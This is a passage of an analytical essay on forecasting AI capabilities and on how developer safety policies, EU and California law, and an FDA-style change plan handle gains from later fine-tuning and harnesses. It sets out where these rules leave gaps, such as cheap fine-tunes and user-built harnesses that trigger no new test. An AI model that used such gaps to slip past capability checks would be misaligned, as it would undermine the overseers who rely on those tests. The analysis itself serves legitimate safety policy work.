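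Naam rescaled Anthropic's numbers to Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) and found that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Greenblatt questioned whether the rescaling was meaningful. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) accepted the rescaling but still counted the result as a break in the trend. He reasoned that if Claude models have weaknesses that lower their ECI scores, a model that catches up despite those weaknesses has improved more than its rank shows.

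Both descriptions can be true. The break matters to anyone planning for Anthropic's next model. Anyone forecasting when some company would reach a given general level had little reason to change the date, at least on the public data. Anthropic attributed the gain to human research, and Mowshowitz attributed it to the company's success in training a larger model, so it was weak evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development. In November, METR's data on unreleased models provided stronger evidence of this. The public models alone were still consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at the old rate, but the unreleased models were not.

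Mythos Preview was ahead of the rest of the industry in cyberattacks. On Epoch AI's cyber index, it was about seven months ahead of trend, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a 90% interval of one to five months. A forecaster who relied on the general index would have been roughly right about general progress but surprised by the cyberattack skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

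### Progress, skills and dates

Extending recent results has worked best so far for forecasting aggregate progress across the industry. Epoch AI's public index has grown by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a forecaster who extended it would have done fairly well. The same method would have failed on Anthropic's internal index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The input method is less useful while its range for efficiency runs from 1 to 50, though it would probably give earlier warning if chips or money ran short. For particular skills, none of the three methods has a good record, and targeted methods that use small models or expert solutions are more promising.

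Dates are the hardest to forecast, because small errors in the growth rate accumulate and any error in the starting level shifts the date by months. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Reaching a working month, or 167 hours, would take another 3.8 doublings. A model would get there in May 2027 if each doubling takes four months, or in spring 2028 if each takes seven. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the human times would move the May 2027 date by five months in either direction. If real research tasks are harder by a constant factor of 33, models would reach the equivalent for real work 20 months after May 2027, in early 2029, and later still if the gap is widening, as Naam believes.

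Experts disagree about dates for much the same reasons. After METR's report on Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote that an intelligence explosion seemed likely in 2027 after all. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superintelligent AI researcher that year below 50%, though not far below, and thought some people were overreacting. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the most alarmed forecasters belong to a small circle. Their estimates moved together after a single report whose key evidence the public can't see, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

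## How release tests and rules allow for later gains

A pre-release test measures one checkpoint in one harness, with one budget, on one date, but the decision to release the model covers everything that customers, competitors and criminals may later do with it. A test result can soon be out of date. The checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI first tested, for example, was probably weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received. Developers can leave a margin for later gains, test again when something changes, or agree in advance which changes they will make.

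### A margin below the danger line

Davidson and colleagues argue that a measurement of a dangerous capability is only a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better way to use the same model. They recommend testing with the best enhancements available and then adding a safety buffer, so that protective measures, such as restricted access, start at a lower level of capability than the one developers consider dangerous.

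Compute-equivalent gain can be used to set the size of the buffer. Let *T* be the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous without later enhancements, and *G* the gain expected from those enhancements. Protections must begin at *T*/*G*. If *T* is 10²⁶ FLOP and *G* is 5, they begin at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would look safe in its release test, but the enhancements could make it perform like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

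The line depends heavily on the estimate of *G*. The last column of this table assumes a developer whose effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example.

| Gain from later enhancements | Protections begin at | Time before the developer reaches *T* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 months |
| 5 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 months |
| 20 | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 13 months |
| 220 | 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 24 months |

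The figure of 220 comes from WebGPT, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned to use a web browser. The browser alone gave a gain above 13 on one set of questions. On another, TruthfulQA, the gain reached 220 when the system also wrote several answers and submitted the highest-rated one. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in such individual figures and suspect that each further enhancement for the same task adds less. Setting a buffer requires an estimate of the most that enhancements could add to a model in total, which nobody has measured.

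Suppose analysts can say only that *G* lies between 2 and 20, with every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale. A buffer of 5 would have a 60% chance of being too small, and a buffer of 10 would have a 30% chance.

If the buffer is too small, the developer releases a model without protections, and it becomes dangerous once other people have it. A provider that runs the model itself can still add protections later, but a developer that has published the weights can't. If the buffer is too large, the developer restricts models that would never have become dangerous, and security staff or biologists lose legitimate help for months. The protections also cost money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

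A developer can also build the buffer into the pass mark. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and it reached the warning level if it passed half the tasks. The low pass mark sensibly allows for repeated attempts, since a model with a 10% success rate has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 tries. It allows much less for an enhancement that makes an impossible task possible. The harness that never found the producer of *Blow Out* would have scored zero under any pass mark. A narrow addition can also make an impossible task possible in a dangerous field. Davidson and colleagues cite a research agent that other scientists connected to robotic equipment for chemical synthesis.

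Developers that host a model themselves can use a smaller buffer if they monitor its use and can intervene, for example by blocking a risky feature or limiting how often a customer can call the model.

### What happened to a sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, set a sixfold buffer in effective compute and called for new tests after every fourfold increase in that compute and at least every three months. A model that tested just below the buffer line, at one-sixth of the threshold, could therefore grow to two-thirds of the threshold before its next test. That left a factor of only 1.5 for better harnesses, later fine-tuning and errors in the tests.

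Anthropic's history of the policy (2026) reproduces an October 2024 review of the first year. The company had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer, and it admitted that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It had relied instead on past observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

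Some of the tests had also left out basic techniques such as chain of thought or choosing the best of several answers. Davidson and colleagues estimated a ninefold gain from chain of thought. Leaving it out could have used up the entire buffer, although newer models gained less from it. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

After one round of tests finished three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that its staff would not rush. The longer interval probably improves each test, but it also gives users twice as long to find enhancements that the last test missed.

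### What prompts a new test

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) commits Anthropic to a Risk Report every three to six months, and doesn't tie reports to a fixed multiple of compute. Each report covers all the models the company offers to the public and some that only its staff use. Anthropic must also do an extra analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, or if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

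The regular report gives some protection against slow change, because it is due even if nobody has noticed a gain. Between reports, almost everything depends on the word "significantly", which the policy doesn't define with a number. The policy also doesn't list a new tool or fine-tuning service as a trigger. For the policy's higher danger levels, Anthropic does recommend that every leading developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights. The company says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

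OpenAI's list of triggers is more specific. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to a new or updated deployment if it could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples are

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- an agent that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
- a significant change in how an existing model is offered, such as fine-tuning access, published weights or major new features
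- a small update or a distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability

The third item covers changes in capability that leave the weights alone, so the framework applies to more than new models. The fourth has a practical weakness, because OpenAI can discover an unexpected gain only by testing for it. A footnote adds that fine-tuned, distilled or compressed versions of a model below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain.

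OpenAI tries to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It tests with the strongest settings, the best available harness and a version that rarely refuses, and it says testers should fine-tune the model if OpenAI expects to publish its weights. It still treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, and promises to reassess them as techniques improve.

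OpenAI made such a reassessment between August and September 2026. It first said that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and *Path to Astra* reports that after more tests the company concluded that it did. The judgement was about the model "with the right tools and access", so it concerned a system and not only a set of weights. OpenAI had also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would move the first check from release into training, where Astra's successors will gain many of their abilities.

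Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind initially set numerical intervals for testing. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold growth in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The February 2025 version instead described early-warning tests with an alert threshold low enough to flag a model that might become dangerous before the next round. This threshold provides a safety buffer between tests, but the company did not specify a general multiple for it.

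All three companies decide for themselves whether a change is large enough to matter. Outside review could correct a bad decision, but Anthropic guarantees a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls the first condition a very high bar.

### When the law treats a modified model as new

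Company policies bind only the companies that write them. Laws also have to specify who is responsible after somebody else changes a model. OpenAI now publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework (2026) to explain how it meets its duties under California's law and the European Union's code of practice.

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission explained when a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider itself. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead, which is 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification,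 not for the original model.

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the one-third rule sets the threshold for a modifier at 10²⁵ FLOP. A fine-tune that uses 0.1% of the original compute, as Toolformer's did, takes 3 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than the threshold by a factor of more than 300. Even the example from Davidson and colleagues that used the most compute, fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text, stays well below one third of the original compute despite its large gain in mathematics. The rule spares thousands of small firms from duties meant for large developers, but it is a poor measure of how much a modification adds.

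The original provider still has duties. If it has signed the EU's code of practice, it has agreed to leave a safety margin for, among other things, improvements in capability after the assessment. The code does not set a multiple for this margin, so each signatory has to justify its own.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer therefore can't avoid the law by stopping pre-training just below the threshold and doing the rest of the training afterwards. Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, and the largest developers must explain how they decide that a modification is substantial.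 Someone who fine-tunes a published frontier model for a few thousand dollars does not become a frontier developer, because the threshold applies to the compute that person used.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan sets out the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and its assessment of the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan needs a new review.

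Suppose a program looks for fractures in X-rays. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain the network on images from new scanners, provided the new version finds at least 92% of fractures and correctly clears at least 88% of healthy patients. With these invented numbers, a version that scores 94% and 89% can go to hospitals, but one that scores 95% and 85% can't, even though it finds more fractures. The main advantage of this method is that the manufacturer can't choose an easier test after seeing the results.

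Such a plan would suit a product that changes as often as Cursor's coding agent. A regulator could not examine each checkpoint, but an agreed set of automatic tests could run before every release. The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

It is harder to specify in advance what to test in a general model than in an X-ray program. The X-ray program has one purpose and a right answer for each image, while a general model has uses that nobody listed and may gain abilities that nobody planned. A developer could agree in advance to repeat its cyber and biology tests after every update. This would catch many gains in those fields, but not new abilities that the tests don't cover or enhancements that users make.

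### Two cheap changes

A small fine-tune and a better harness are hard cases for all these rules, because both can make a system much more capable with little or no extra training. In the table, a customer makes the fine-tune with 0.1% of the original training compute, and the new harness requires no training.

| Rule | Customer's small fine-tune | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | no automatic test; the next regular report may take account of it | the same |
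| OpenAI's framework | opening the fine-tuning service can require a test; each customer's job does not | a major new feature from OpenAI can require a test; a user's own harness does not |
| EU one-third rule | customer does not become a provider | no training compute, so the rule does not apply |
| California's law | customer does not become a frontier developer | probably not a modified model |
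| FDA change plan | outside the plan unless the manufacturer carries it out as agreed | covered if it changes how the device works |

The FDA's method handles changes to the harness best because the agency authorises the whole device. If new software around a network alters its results, the manufacturer has changed the product, even if the weights are the same. Rules for general models mostly focus on the model itself, so they are more likely to cover a change of weights than a change of tools.

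### For and against compute thresholds

Compute thresholds are still useful. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, so a regulator can impose duties before anyone has built a dangerous model. Compute is also a fair guide to general capability among models trained with similar methods. Very few companies can afford the largest runs. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. The largest runs also need many chips, which governments could track.

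Fine-tuning at 0.01% of that cost would take about $5,000, which many people could afford, and no system for monitoring large chip orders would detect it. Fixed thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, developers can match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP two years later using about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The newer model would be far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

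In late 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring capability more directly. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it wants shared limits based on perplexity and other tests, with extra safeguards when a model passes a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is *e* raised to the average loss, so a loss of 2.2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 9. Unlike a compute threshold, perplexity would reflect improvements in the training algorithm. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would also miss any gains from a new harness.

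Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers must test, but a poor way to decide when a model has become dangerous. Judging danger requires tests of the abilities in question, repeated after changes to the model's weights, tools or access. Even then, a user who builds a better harness at home triggers no new test. The provider of a hosted model may notice the harness from the requests it receives, but a developer who publishes a model's weights has to allow for such harnesses before release.
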